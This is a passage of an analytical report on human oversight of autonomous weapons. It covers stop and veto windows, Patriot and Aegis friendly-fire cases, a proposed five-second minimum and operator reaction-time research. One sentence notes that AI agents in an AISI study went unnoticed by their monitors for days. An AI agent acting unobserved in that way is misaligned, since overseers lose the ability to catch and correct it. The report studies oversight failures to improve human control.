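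Under the Pentagon's announcement, republished by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, lawyers should generally complete a required legal review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. If an approval authority has not acted within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. Every obstacle to approval must have a named owner, a timeline and a route for escalation. The department also has 30 days to create a single process for authorising tested systems to operate, meant to cut authorisation time from months to days or weeks.

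Other provisions reduce repeated work. If one part of the department has approved a comparable system, officials must use the existing documents to speed up their decision. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. When tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials can give interim approval. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, this would let operators use the system while others finish the long-term paperwork. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work.

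Hegseth later issued a corrected copy of the guidance, dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that it removes references to a deputy general counsel for the office that manages unmanned systems. Completed legal reviews now go to the department's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. None of the corrections she lists changes the 10-day or 30-day limits. Officials must record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction" and report them to the task force.

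These limits apply to getting counter-drone systems into use. According to the Pentagon's announcement, the memorandum does not change the rules for operating them, so a 30-day limit does not delay a decision to shoot at a drone. Commanders already had wide discretion over that decision under guidance that Hegseth signed on 8 December 2025. The Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* says the guidance replaced about ten older memoranda and empowered commanders on the ground to defend their airspace.

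Even a commander with that discretion needs to know where it applies. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that in May 2025 the Pentagon's policy office and the military services had different lists of the facilities and assets covered by a counter-drone law. A commander whose base appears on only one list may have to ask a lawyer whether she has authority before acting. Agreeing on one list in peacetime would remove that delay without removing any check on the decision to fire.

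Making officials answer for delay is sensible, but the memorandum puts more pressure on officials who refuse than on those who approve. An official must sign and report a refusal, so an overworked one may find it easier to approve. The tests and safety reviews must then be good enough to catch a bad weapon before it reaches that official. Making officials answer for delay would also be useful for stop orders, with a time limit in minutes instead of days.

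### Delegating in advance

Requiring approval before each attack may defeat its purpose if approval is too slow. A commander who expects to wait hours for each answer will ask for permission in advance, covering a whole patrol or every target of a certain kind. A person has still formally approved the use of force, but without seeing the targets. If a patrol meets a possible target every ten minutes, one approval for 24 hours covers 144 decisions. A junior officer's quick check of each target might provide more human control than a general's careful review of one blanket request.

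Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told The Washington Times in 2024 that he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. He expected a responsible person who understood the technology's limits to decide whether to deploy it. Horowitz takes a similar view. This approach suits a missile in flight better than a system that patrols for days.

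The reply is that commanders can delegate authority without giving up control. In the air tasking cycle, they delegate to other people, who are often closer to events and have fresher information. A mission commander in a radar aircraft may judge an urgent target better than a headquarters working from yesterday's list. When commanders delegate to a machine, they can still limit its authority to a type of target, an area and a period. In the patrol example, shortening the permission from 24 hours to four would reduce the number of decisions it covers from 144 to 24.

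Those limits help only if they match the danger. Permission to attack ships of a certain type in an empty sea for an hour is fairly narrow, but permission to attack lorries on a public road is dangerous even for ten minutes, because soldiers and civilians both drive lorries. Whoever supervises the delegated system also needs authority to stop it without asking again. Otherwise the army has removed the slow approval for starting an attack but kept it for stopping one, which was the commander's original problem.

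Moving authority closer to the target does not prevent mistakes either. On 9 February 2026, US border protection staff near El Paso, Texas, who had authority to act, fired a Pentagon laser at what they took for drug cartel drones. The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland* reports that the objects were metallic party balloons. The aviation authorities then temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of the city's airport.

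### Iran Air Flight 655

A far worse misidentification occurred on 3 July 1988. The USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The cruiser's crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter, and the captain approved an attack that killed all 290 people aboard. The official US investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the following times in Coordinated Universal Time.

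| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:47 | Flight 655 takes off and the ship's radar detects it |
| About 06:49 | The crew begins radio warnings |
| About 06:51 | The captain informs his headquarters that he intends to fire if the aircraft keeps approaching |
| 06:54:22 | The ship launches two missiles |
| 06:54:43 | The missiles hit the airliner |

Investigators estimated that the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He had reason to think his ship was in danger. An operator had associated the aircraft with a military identification code, probably because his equipment had picked up another aircraft at Bandar Abbas. Crew members also told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship.

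The ship's recordings showed the airliner climbing steadily along a civilian air route and transmitting a civilian code. The machine had the correct altitude but people reported it wrongly, so this was not automation bias, in which people trust a faulty machine too much. The investigators thought stress and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted how some of the crew understood the data.

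The captain had far longer than the three seconds in the Iron Dome example, but he had to distinguish fighters from airliners over the Gulf, which is harder than choosing among rockets. A few more minutes might have helped, although the crew could have spent them repeating the same false report. Asking a second person to read the altitude directly from the display would have taken seconds and tested the claim that made the aircraft seem most threatening. After launch, anyone who realised the mistake had 21 seconds to act.

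## Systems that fire unless a human stops them

Some weapons show an operator what they are about to attack, and attack unless the operator stops them. The Vincennes, by contrast, would not have fired on Flight 655 if its captain had done nothing.

### The veto design

Engineers described this arrangement long before diplomats began to debate autonomous weapons. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out ten levels at which a person and a computer can divide a task. At level 5, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it chooses an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it. From level 7 upwards, the computer acts first and the person learns about it afterwards, if at all.

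In 2000 Sheridan and two colleagues published a revised scale whose level 6 gives the person "a restricted time to veto". Sharkey later used the same words for level 4 of his own scale. The machine works the same way under Sheridan's original and revised scales, but only the original requires that the person have enough time to veto.

Level 6 has an advantage when the machine is usually right. Suppose a system proposes 100 attacks, of which 90 are justified and 10 are mistakes. The operator correctly judges every proposal she sees, but misses one in twenty because she is looking at another screen. On average, her misses would stop 4.5 justified attacks if the system required her approval, but would let through 0.5 mistaken attacks if it fired unless she vetoed. The veto design therefore does less harm if a mistaken attack is less than nine times as bad as a missed justified one.

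That trade-off favours a veto for a ship's missile defence, but the case for a veto weakens quickly as the machine makes more mistakes. If half of its proposed attacks are mistakes, a veto is better only when a mistaken attack does less harm than failing to make a justified one, which is seldom true of a patrol among civilians.

The example also assumes that the operator can object before the veto window closes. If she needs permission first, even a one-minute telephone call may take too long.

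### Aegis and Phalanx

The Vincennes carried Aegis, the US Navy's main ship-defence system, which connects a ship's radar, computers and missile launchers. P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) describes four modes, and crews could override the system in all of them. In semi-automatic mode, people work with the computer to decide when to shoot. In "automatic special", people set priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer works out how to meet them. In automatic mode, the operators still receive the data but the system works without them. In "casualty" mode, the system does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit.

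Operators see each aircraft or missile as a symbol on a display, with its course, speed and likely identity. They can cancel an engagement, and Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes a fire-inhibit switch that blocks all launches.

The time operators have to intervene depends mainly on the threat's distance and speed. A missile that the radar picks up 25 kilometres away arrives in about 83 seconds if it flies at 300 metres per second, and in about 28 seconds at 900 metres per second. The veto window is shorter than this because the ship's own missile needs time to reach the threat. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, puts the supervisory windows in Aegis and the land-based Patriot missile system in the "low single-digit seconds". It gives no measurements for either system, so the figure is best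 read as a rough estimate.

In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile fired by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. Both crew members ejected safely, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. The article does not report which mode the ship's weapons were in, so the case shows a misidentification but not necessarily a failed human veto.

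Phalanx leaves a human even less time than Aegis does, because it is a gun that targets threats that have already got past a ship's missiles. In automatic mode it searches for targets with its own radar, tracks them and fires. If it opens fire at 1,500 metres, a missile flying at 300 metres per second would reach the ship in five seconds, and one flying at 900 metres per second would reach it in 1.7 seconds.

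An operator can order the gun to hold fire, which prevents further shots but doesn't affect shells already in the air. Her more useful decision usually comes earlier, when she chooses whether to switch the automatic mode on and when to switch it off. If a friendly helicopter is due to land, a crew that turns the mode off beforehand doesn't have to react in time to stop the gun from firing at it.

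### The Lohatla accident

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured more than a dozen others during an exercise at the Lohatla training ground. The weapon, a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon, swung away from its target area and fired towards neighbouring gun positions.

The cause of the Lohatla accident is disputed, though people still cite it as an early case of a robot weapon killing soldiers on its own side. Early press reports raised the possibility of a computer fault, but South African officials later attributed the accident to a mechanical failure. If the officials were right, no software chose the soldiers as targets, and the accident is weak evidence about autonomous targeting.

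It is better evidence about stopping a gun. Both barrels together can fire about 18 rounds a second, so if a soldier took two seconds to reach an emergency switch, the gun would already have fired about 36 rounds. A veto over the targeting software would also be useless if a broken part had moved the barrels. The crew would then need a separate way to cut the firing circuit, or a solid metal stop that prevents the gun from turning towards people.

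### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot, which the US Army has used since the 1980s, has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if the operator authorises the attack, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless the operator halts the engagement. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, also writes that a crew can put its launchers on standby, which prevents the system from firing, and that an operator can abort a missile in flight.

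John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had by then worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. He calls the automatic mode mostly "all-or-none", because it gives operators few chances to influence an engagement once it has begun. The contractor had adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have operated at the edge of space during a nuclear war, whereas Patriot operates lower, where there are many more objects it can mistake for a target.

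When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. They turned it on during the 1991 Gulf War because engagements with Iraqi Scud missiles were too fast and complex for a person to control step by step. Hawley thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning of the dangers of automated air defence, but the Army did not act on it.

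### The loss of the RAF Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a new symbol appeared on their radar display, indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was coming directly towards them. They sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They then fired in what they believed was self-defence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command also investigated and concluded that the crew had followed their procedures and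 rules of engagement.

The inquiry identified eight contributory factors, including the criteria Patriot's software used to classify missiles. The criteria covered flight path and other characteristics, and were broad enough to include many anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

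The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the airmen did not know about. A working reply to the encrypted challenge would have prevented the attack. The battery could also have used a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft carried, but nobody had loaded it. The inquiry also listed the rules of engagement, the routes for returning aircraft and misleading instructions about flying without the identification equipment.

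The inquiry cites "autonomous" operation as another factor, meaning that the crew had no direct link to battalion headquarters, not that the battery fired by itself. The unit's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them a friendly aircraft.

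It isn't clear that this was a failed veto. The Ministry of Defence describes the crew as launching the missile, which suggests they approved the shot. Hawley blames both 2003 losses on the Army's reliance on the automatic mode but doesn't say who or what triggered this launch. Either way, the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so a formal right to refuse would have changed little unless the operators had felt free to use it.

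### One minute or ten seconds

The operators had about one minute, according to the British inquiry. FlightGlobal reports that they had less than a minute and that the battery engaged the Tornado from 25 kilometres away.

A much shorter figure appears in recent policy debates. According to an April 2026 paper by ARI, the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and the missile's impact. The paper cites *Patriot Wars*, but that work does not contain the figure. It appears in Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a review of how the Army considered human performance in Patriot's design. There, "less than 10 seconds" is the time for the engagement decision and does not include the missile's flight.

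ARI's version is also physically implausible. Even with no time allowed for detection or a decision, a missile that covered 25 kilometres in ten seconds would average 2.5 kilometres per second, well above the speeds usually published for Patriot missiles. The Tornado was flying towards the battery, but at a few hundred metres per second it would have shortened the distance by only a few kilometres.

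Hawley's original figure is harder to dismiss, because he had worked with the classified findings of the American investigations, but the inquiry's estimate of one minute is better supported. Hawley does not explain his number, and he gives it as an example of decisions about ballistic missiles, although Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. He may have been counting only the last part of the minute, or the time the crew actually took.

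The lesson of the accident depends on how much time the crew had. If they had less than ten seconds, almost no operator could have checked the system's classification. If they had a minute, they had some time to hesitate, but their training had taught them not to. The inquiry concluded that if they had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

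### The loss of the F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders tried to add a human step. They left the automatic mode on but put the launchers on standby, so a person would have to return a launcher to ready before it could fire.

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. At battalion headquarters, the tactical director ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a possible attack, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were still in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. When its missile began to search for the nonexistent target with its own seeker, it found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

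The safeguard failed because one order both readied the launchers and gave permission to fire. If the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode, the same order would only have readied the launchers, and the system would have waited for another decision. The director's mistake also made any veto much less useful, since a person who doesn't know that an attack has been ordered has no reason to cancel it.

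An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it judged that he had enough evidence to end the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this unfair and attributes it to hindsight. He doubts the launch crew even knew they had engaged an aircraft. He does not state how long anyone had to abort the missile, so readers cannot judge from his account whether a timely stop was realistic.

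### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. These results are part of the automatic mode's record.

Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two mistaken engagements amount to one for every 20,500 flights. But crews engaged only nine real missiles, so the two mistakes made up 18% of all engagements. When there are few enemy targets, a system can identify almost every friendly aircraft correctly and still make a large share of its attacks on friendly ones.

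This rate is only a rough measure of reliability, because some aircraft never came near a Patriot battery and others passed several. The F/A-18 case also began with a false track, not a misclassified aircraft. Still, the imbalance was extreme. The Defense Science Board noted that the automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but suited this war poorly. It also criticised the identification equipment, whose weaknesses had already appeared in many exercises, and the poor sharing of data among air-defence systems. It recommended more operator oversight and control.

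Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* goes further, arguing that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the Tornado's loss. The British findings suggest a more complicated explanation, since a working identification reply would have saved the aircraft even with the same software. Brookings also accepts that other systems might have prevented the loss if they had worked.

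Hawley traces the problem to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Prewar tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but training did not incorporate the warnings. The developers left operators to handle whatever the software could not, without checking whether people could.

After the second loss, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred crews from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. This prevented further mistaken attacks but increased the risk of missing a missile. Hawley observes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request permission, so the new rule in effect took Patriot out of combat. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the rule was never seriously tested.

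The Army later changed its training and gave Patriot's command chain more oversight of decisions to fire. In 2006 it also tested new software and a larger command team that could replace the two people who had run engagements from a van. According to Hawley, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still too common in the test. He thought the crews had not been properly trained for it.

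### A five-second minimum

In 2026 the American advocacy group ARI proposed that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement. Operational commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Other proposals are less specific. *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a legal scholar's commentary in JURIST, lists suggested standards such as "sufficient time" and "timely intervention", which do not specify a number that an engineer could program.

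ARI argues that such a rule is increasingly needed because newer weapons use machine learning. Engineers can in principle trace why the older Aegis and Patriot software produced a particular result, but a system that has learned from data may fail without warning in unfamiliar conditions. The group accepts that automation is valuable, particularly where the enemy has cut communications, and does not ask for a ban.

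ARI bases its five-second figure largely on research into drivers who take back control from automated cars. On ARI's reading, people form almost no useful picture of a situation in less than three seconds, and their understanding improves until about seven. Five seconds is in the middle of that range. ARI calls it a minimum, so commanders could require longer windows for doubtful targets or places with many civilians.

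The argument is weaker at the upper end. ARI cites combat research in which delays of about ten seconds in position updates made identification worse. Those soldiers were working with old information, not taking ten seconds to think about current information. The research shows that waiting can be harmful when targets move, but Congress can't use it to determine when extra thinking time stops being useful.

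The exemptions cover defences against incoming munitions. Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect armoured vehicles, destroy rockets and anti-tank missiles within milliseconds. Other systems shoot down artillery shells and mortar bombs within seconds of detecting them. A five-second pause would make these defences useless, and it would use up the whole interval in the Phalanx example above. As with Iron Dome, firing by mistake is also usually less serious than failing to fire at a real threat.

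A person or program has to classify the target before the exemption can apply, and the classification can be wrong. Patriot labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and reported a ballistic missile before it killed the F/A-18 pilot. A rule that exempted incoming munitions would probably have exempted both engagements, although ARI uses these losses to argue for the pause. An exemption based on the surrounding airspace would be safer. It could apply where no friendly or civilian aircraft should be flying, and lapse in airspace as crowded as that over Iraq in 2003.

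Critics can also object that an enemy without the pause, such as China or Russia, might strike first. ARI acknowledges this risk but replies that American systems already operate with network delays, that the fastest ones keep a short window for supervision, and that commanders would have a waiver. The reply is reasonable for a strike on a parked vehicle, which will probably still be there in five seconds. It is less convincing for a fight between two armed drones, where the slower side may not survive the pause. A commander who expects many such fights will want a standing waiver, and Congress would then have to monitor whether the waiver had become normal practice.

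Even five seconds may not be enough for an operator to understand a recommendation. ARI proposes five seconds, but also argues that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot properly assess and override a recommendation. It responds that judgement requires time, but also training, clear displays and commanders who expect operators to question the machine. ARI also concedes that the Tornado case does not prove that five seconds would have prevented the loss.

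A five-second countdown can leave an operator much less than five seconds to consider each target. If a system recommends 20 targets at once and all 20 countdowns run together, she has an average of a quarter of a second for each. Running the countdowns one after another would give her five seconds per target but would delay the last attack by 100 seconds. She might also approve every recommendation out of habit. Firlej and Taeihagh report that a US delegation told a UN expert group that an operator "reflexively pressing a button" exercises little, if any, judgement.

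The proposal would also need to specify what happens when the five seconds run out. ARI says it wants human approval to be the norm, but a law that required only a pause would also permit Sheridan and Verplank's level 6, in which the weapon fires if nobody objects. ARI would therefore need to add that the system must cancel the attack if nobody responds.

Both versions leave the decision to the operator. If she had to ask the six offices for permission to object, their reply would take thousands of times as long as the veto window.

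| Case | Time available to a person | How many times it fits into 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Trophy or Iron Fist stopping a rocket | None; the system acts in milliseconds | Not applicable |
| Phalanx example, missile at 900 metres per second | At most 1.7 seconds | At least 150,000 |
| Phalanx example, missile at 300 metres per second | At most 5 seconds | At least 51,840 |
| Minimum proposed by ARI | 5 seconds | 51,840 |
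| Tornado decision, according to Hawley in 2007 | Less than 10 seconds | More than 25,920 |
| Tornado decision, according to the Ministry of Defence | About 1 minute | About 4,320 |
| Imagined authorisation procedure | 72 hours before a stop | 1 |

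## How long people take to notice a fault and decide to intervene

A veto window is useful only to an operator who has realised that something is wrong. That realisation makes up the first two terms of the latency sum, *notice* and *decide*, and either alone can last longer than the harm window.

### Perceiving, understanding and predicting

Situation awareness is researchers' term for a person's grasp of what is happening around her. Mica Endsley, an American engineer who studies how people work with machines, divides it into three levels. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) summarises them as perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next.

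The commander in the opening case perceives that her system has marked a lorry. She understands that the lorry is civilian and that the system has classed it as a target. She then predicts that the same thing will happen to the next lorry. The *notice* stage lasts until she understands what the mark means, because until then she has seen the fault without recognising it. Prediction belongs mostly to the *decide* stage, since she will ask for a stop only if she expects more attacks.

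A person can perceive everything correctly and still misunderstand it. Slides by Endsley's company, SA Technologies, list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible example. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. A pilot who was wrong about the autopilot's mode would not have found the error by checking the number again. Similarly, a clear display would not have helped the Patriot director who did not know that his batteries were in automatic.

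Operators lose awareness when they have too much to do, but also when they have too little and become bored or complacent. Cummings and Mitchell estimate that operators can take from seconds to minutes to recognise a problem after it starts. It can take much longer if nobody is watching live, as AISI found when its agents went unnoticed for days.

### People who only watch

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task and the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise. After the program failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept over the task. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people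 receive information without working on it.

A later experiment with 30 people had a similar result. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that people recovered less well from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the task.

These results point to a problem for weapons with a human on the loop. The supervisor watches while the machine works properly and has to take over when it doesn't, and her long period of watching puts her at a disadvantage at that point. A unit could keep her involved by giving her regular work on the targets, but that would use up some of the time that automation was supposed to save. Both experiments used laboratory tasks, so they show the direction of the effect but not how many seconds a weapons supervisor would lose.

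### Take-over times in automated cars

Studies of automated driving have measured this delay in seconds. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants. In each, a car was driving itself when an alert or a visible hazard, such as a stationary vehicle, required the driver to act. The take-over time runs from the alert or hazard until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

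Drivers' average take-over time was 2.72 seconds across 520 sets of results, with averages for individual sets ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest average came from a test that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, of which they used about a third. Drivers with time to spare often check their mirrors or adjust their seats first, so a long take-over time does not mean they were unable to react faster.

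Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average take-over time |
|---|---|
| A longer time limit instead of a shorter one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of staying alert | 1.19 seconds slower |
| An alert instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
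| Second take-over instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration come from five or fewer studies each, so they are less certain than the others.

For safety, the slowest drivers matter more than the average one. The published averages leave out people who never reacted, which makes drivers look faster than they were. Quick reactions can also be unsafe, and in several experiments drivers under time pressure braked or steered dangerously hard. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to set a general safe time limit. This weakens the case for ARI's five-second minimum, which relies largely on such research. Earlier reviews of this research suggested longer limits. According to one, anything under seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted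 driver, and according to another, ten seconds is adequate.

### From drivers to weapons supervisors

An average of 2.72 seconds is probably too low an estimate of how long a person takes to stop a weapon. In 486 of the 520 sets of results, the driver received an alert to act, and the response was timed from that alert. A weapon that has mistaken a civilian lorry for a military one may give no alert, because nothing is wrong according to its own classification. Minutes or days may pass before anyone realises they need to intervene, and the driving experiments with alerts don't measure that delay.

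The driver's decision is also simpler than the commander's. She may have to choose between braking and steering, but she knows she must not hit the car in front. The commander has to work out, perhaps from a blurred video, whether a lorry is carrying families or ammunition, and she knows that stopping the system may leave soldiers unprotected.

The weapons supervisor has some advantages over a driver. Her unit can train her, forbid her to hold a phone and put the stop switch under her hand. Having her hand free and already at the switch could save a good deal of time, since Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and process the alert.

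These effects probably work in the same direction for weapons, even if the number of seconds differs. Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction between simulated and real roads, since nearly all the driving experiments used simulators. The effect of practice is especially relevant because many of the averages include people who had already taken over once, while a supervisor facing a rare fault is like someone taking over for the first time. Drills with realistic faults would give her that first experience before a real fault occurs.

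### Supervising many systems at once

Armies hope to have one person supervise several uncrewed vehicles, which adds a further delay because a vehicle may need her while she is busy with another. Cummings and Mitchell adapt a formula from research on ground robots to estimate how many vehicles she can manage:

**Number supervised = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1**

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator takes to deal with it once she turns to it. Waiting time is the delay before that, when the vehicle needs her but she is busy elsewhere or hasn't noticed. The division gives the number of other vehicles she can attend to before the first one needs her again, and the 1 adds that first vehicle.

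Suppose each vehicle can work alone for 300 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. If no vehicle has to wait for that attention, one person could supervise 300/30 + 1 = 11 vehicles. If each vehicle waits 30 seconds first, the number falls to 300/60 + 1 = 6.

The operator could handle even 11 vehicles only if she never rested, since at 30 seconds each they fill the whole 330-second cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance deteriorated significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping to that limit would allow only seven vehicles, before accounting for any waiting time.

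Cummings and Mitchell tested these ideas in a simulation in which each participant supervised four armed drones attacking enemy air defences. The drones followed planned routes. The participant changed the plans when something unexpected happened and gave some of the commands to arm and fire. When the researchers included waiting times, the number of drones they predicted one person could supervise fell by up to 67%. The main cause was lost situation awareness, meaning that the operator had not noticed that a drone needed attention. With a more automated design, in which people step in only for exceptions, the number still fell by 36%.

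The simulation also included a small approval procedure in which participants could ask to postpone a strike and received an answer after five seconds. A request made 15 minutes ahead was almost certain to succeed, but one made just before the deadline had no chance, which the researchers thought was probably realistic. Such a rule helps keep a large operation on schedule, but it works poorly for someone who has just seen a civilian near the target, because late information is often the most important.

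Cummings and Mitchell describe their result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a dissertation, finds existing formulas of this kind often inaccurate and too optimistic. One reason is that neglect time mixes up what the robot can do with how people behave. Neglect time is also difficult to apply to weapons, because it ends when performance becomes unacceptable, and a drone that is efficiently attacking the wrong lorries may look normal on a status display.

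Averages also hide the delays that build up when several vehicles need help at once. If jamming or a faulty software update sets off ten alerts together and the operator takes 30 seconds to handle each one, the last vehicle waits 270 seconds before she turns to it. If each fault causes irreversible harm after 100 seconds, she can deal with only three in time, even if she works without a pause and makes no mistakes.

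### Time pressure and reliance on the machine

An operator who is short of time can save some by accepting the machine's answer. Boussemart, Donmez, Cummings and colleagues tested this with a simulated missile-planning task in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. They analysed results from 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had five minutes to match Tomahawk cruise missiles to missions. Participants could plan by hand or ask the software for a plan. In one of the two sessions, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again.

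Time pressure doubled the odds that participants would use the software, though the estimate is imprecise because there were so few participants (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Their overall performance did not change significantly.

The experiment shows greater reliance on automation, but not automation bias, because the software's plans always met the essential requirements and participants had no serious errors to miss. The plans were seldom the best available, but relying on them could be sensible. The best performer under time pressure trusted the software's plan and then improved it by changing one pair of assignments. Several others said afterwards that they should have used the software but had been under too much pressure to think of it.

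The danger arises when people rely on a machine as much when it is wrong as when it is right. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes harm from such overreliance ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

People may also hesitate after they have found a fault. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, a legal opinion by Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp, argues that an army will field autonomous weapons because they seem faster and more accurate than people, and that this reputation will make people doubt themselves when they disagree with the weapons. The article gives the example of a Cold War officer who declined to report an apparent missile attack, which proved to be a false alarm, although his computers rated the data as highly reliable.

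Jensen and Sharp want armies to encourage justified interventions and penalise unjustified ones. They would not blame anyone who had good reason to step in, whatever the result. That is fair in principle, but an operator with ten seconds cannot know how an inquiry will later judge her reasons. If she expects more trouble for stopping a weapon wrongly than for letting it continue, she is likely to take longer to *decide*.

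### How much the human contributes

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure whether the person in such a system makes any difference. Their model concerns causal responsibility, meaning a person's actual influence on the outcome, and not moral or legal blame. For a weapon that classifies objects and leaves the final choice to a person, the measure is

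**Responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)**

Z is whether the weapon attacks, and Y is the machine's classification of the object. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero for a certain outcome and one bit for a fair coin toss. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the attack that remains once the classification is known. The measure is 0 if the classification fully determines whether the weapon attacks, and 1 if it provides no information about what the person will do.

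Suppose a machine labels half of all objects as targets. If the operator always follows the label, her responsibility is 0. If she overrules target and non-target labels equally often, her responsibility is about 8% when she overrules one label in 100 and about 47% when she overrules one in ten. The measure captures her influence, not the quality of her judgement, so overruling one label in ten at random would also score 47%.

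To calculate what a sensible operator would do, Douer and Meyer compare how well the human and the machine can tell targets from other objects. They measure this ability, called sensitivity, as the distance in standard deviations between the average readings for targets and for non-targets. If the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the human's, the human's share of responsibility falls below 20%, and if it is more than three times the human's, the share is close to zero. When their sensitivities are equal, the human's share is 40–60% if both are good at the task and 60–80% if both are poor at it.

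The model assumes a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the machine is. The shares are low because such an operator should usually defer to a machine that is much better than she is, not because of laziness or automation bias. She contributes more if she has an independent source of information. She also defers less if she and the designers disagree about how bad different errors are, for example because she considers a civilian death far worse than they assumed.

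Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be misleading. In their model, a human on the loop can have the same share of responsibility as a human in the loop, since both combine the same information before the weapon acts. This holds only if the operator always acts in time. Time pressure would probably also make her worse at telling targets from other objects, which in the model would reduce her share further.

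They also describe a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which an operator has a duty but lacks the power to carry it out. The commander is in this position for seventy-two hours.

### Approval in Ukraine and the testimony to Congress

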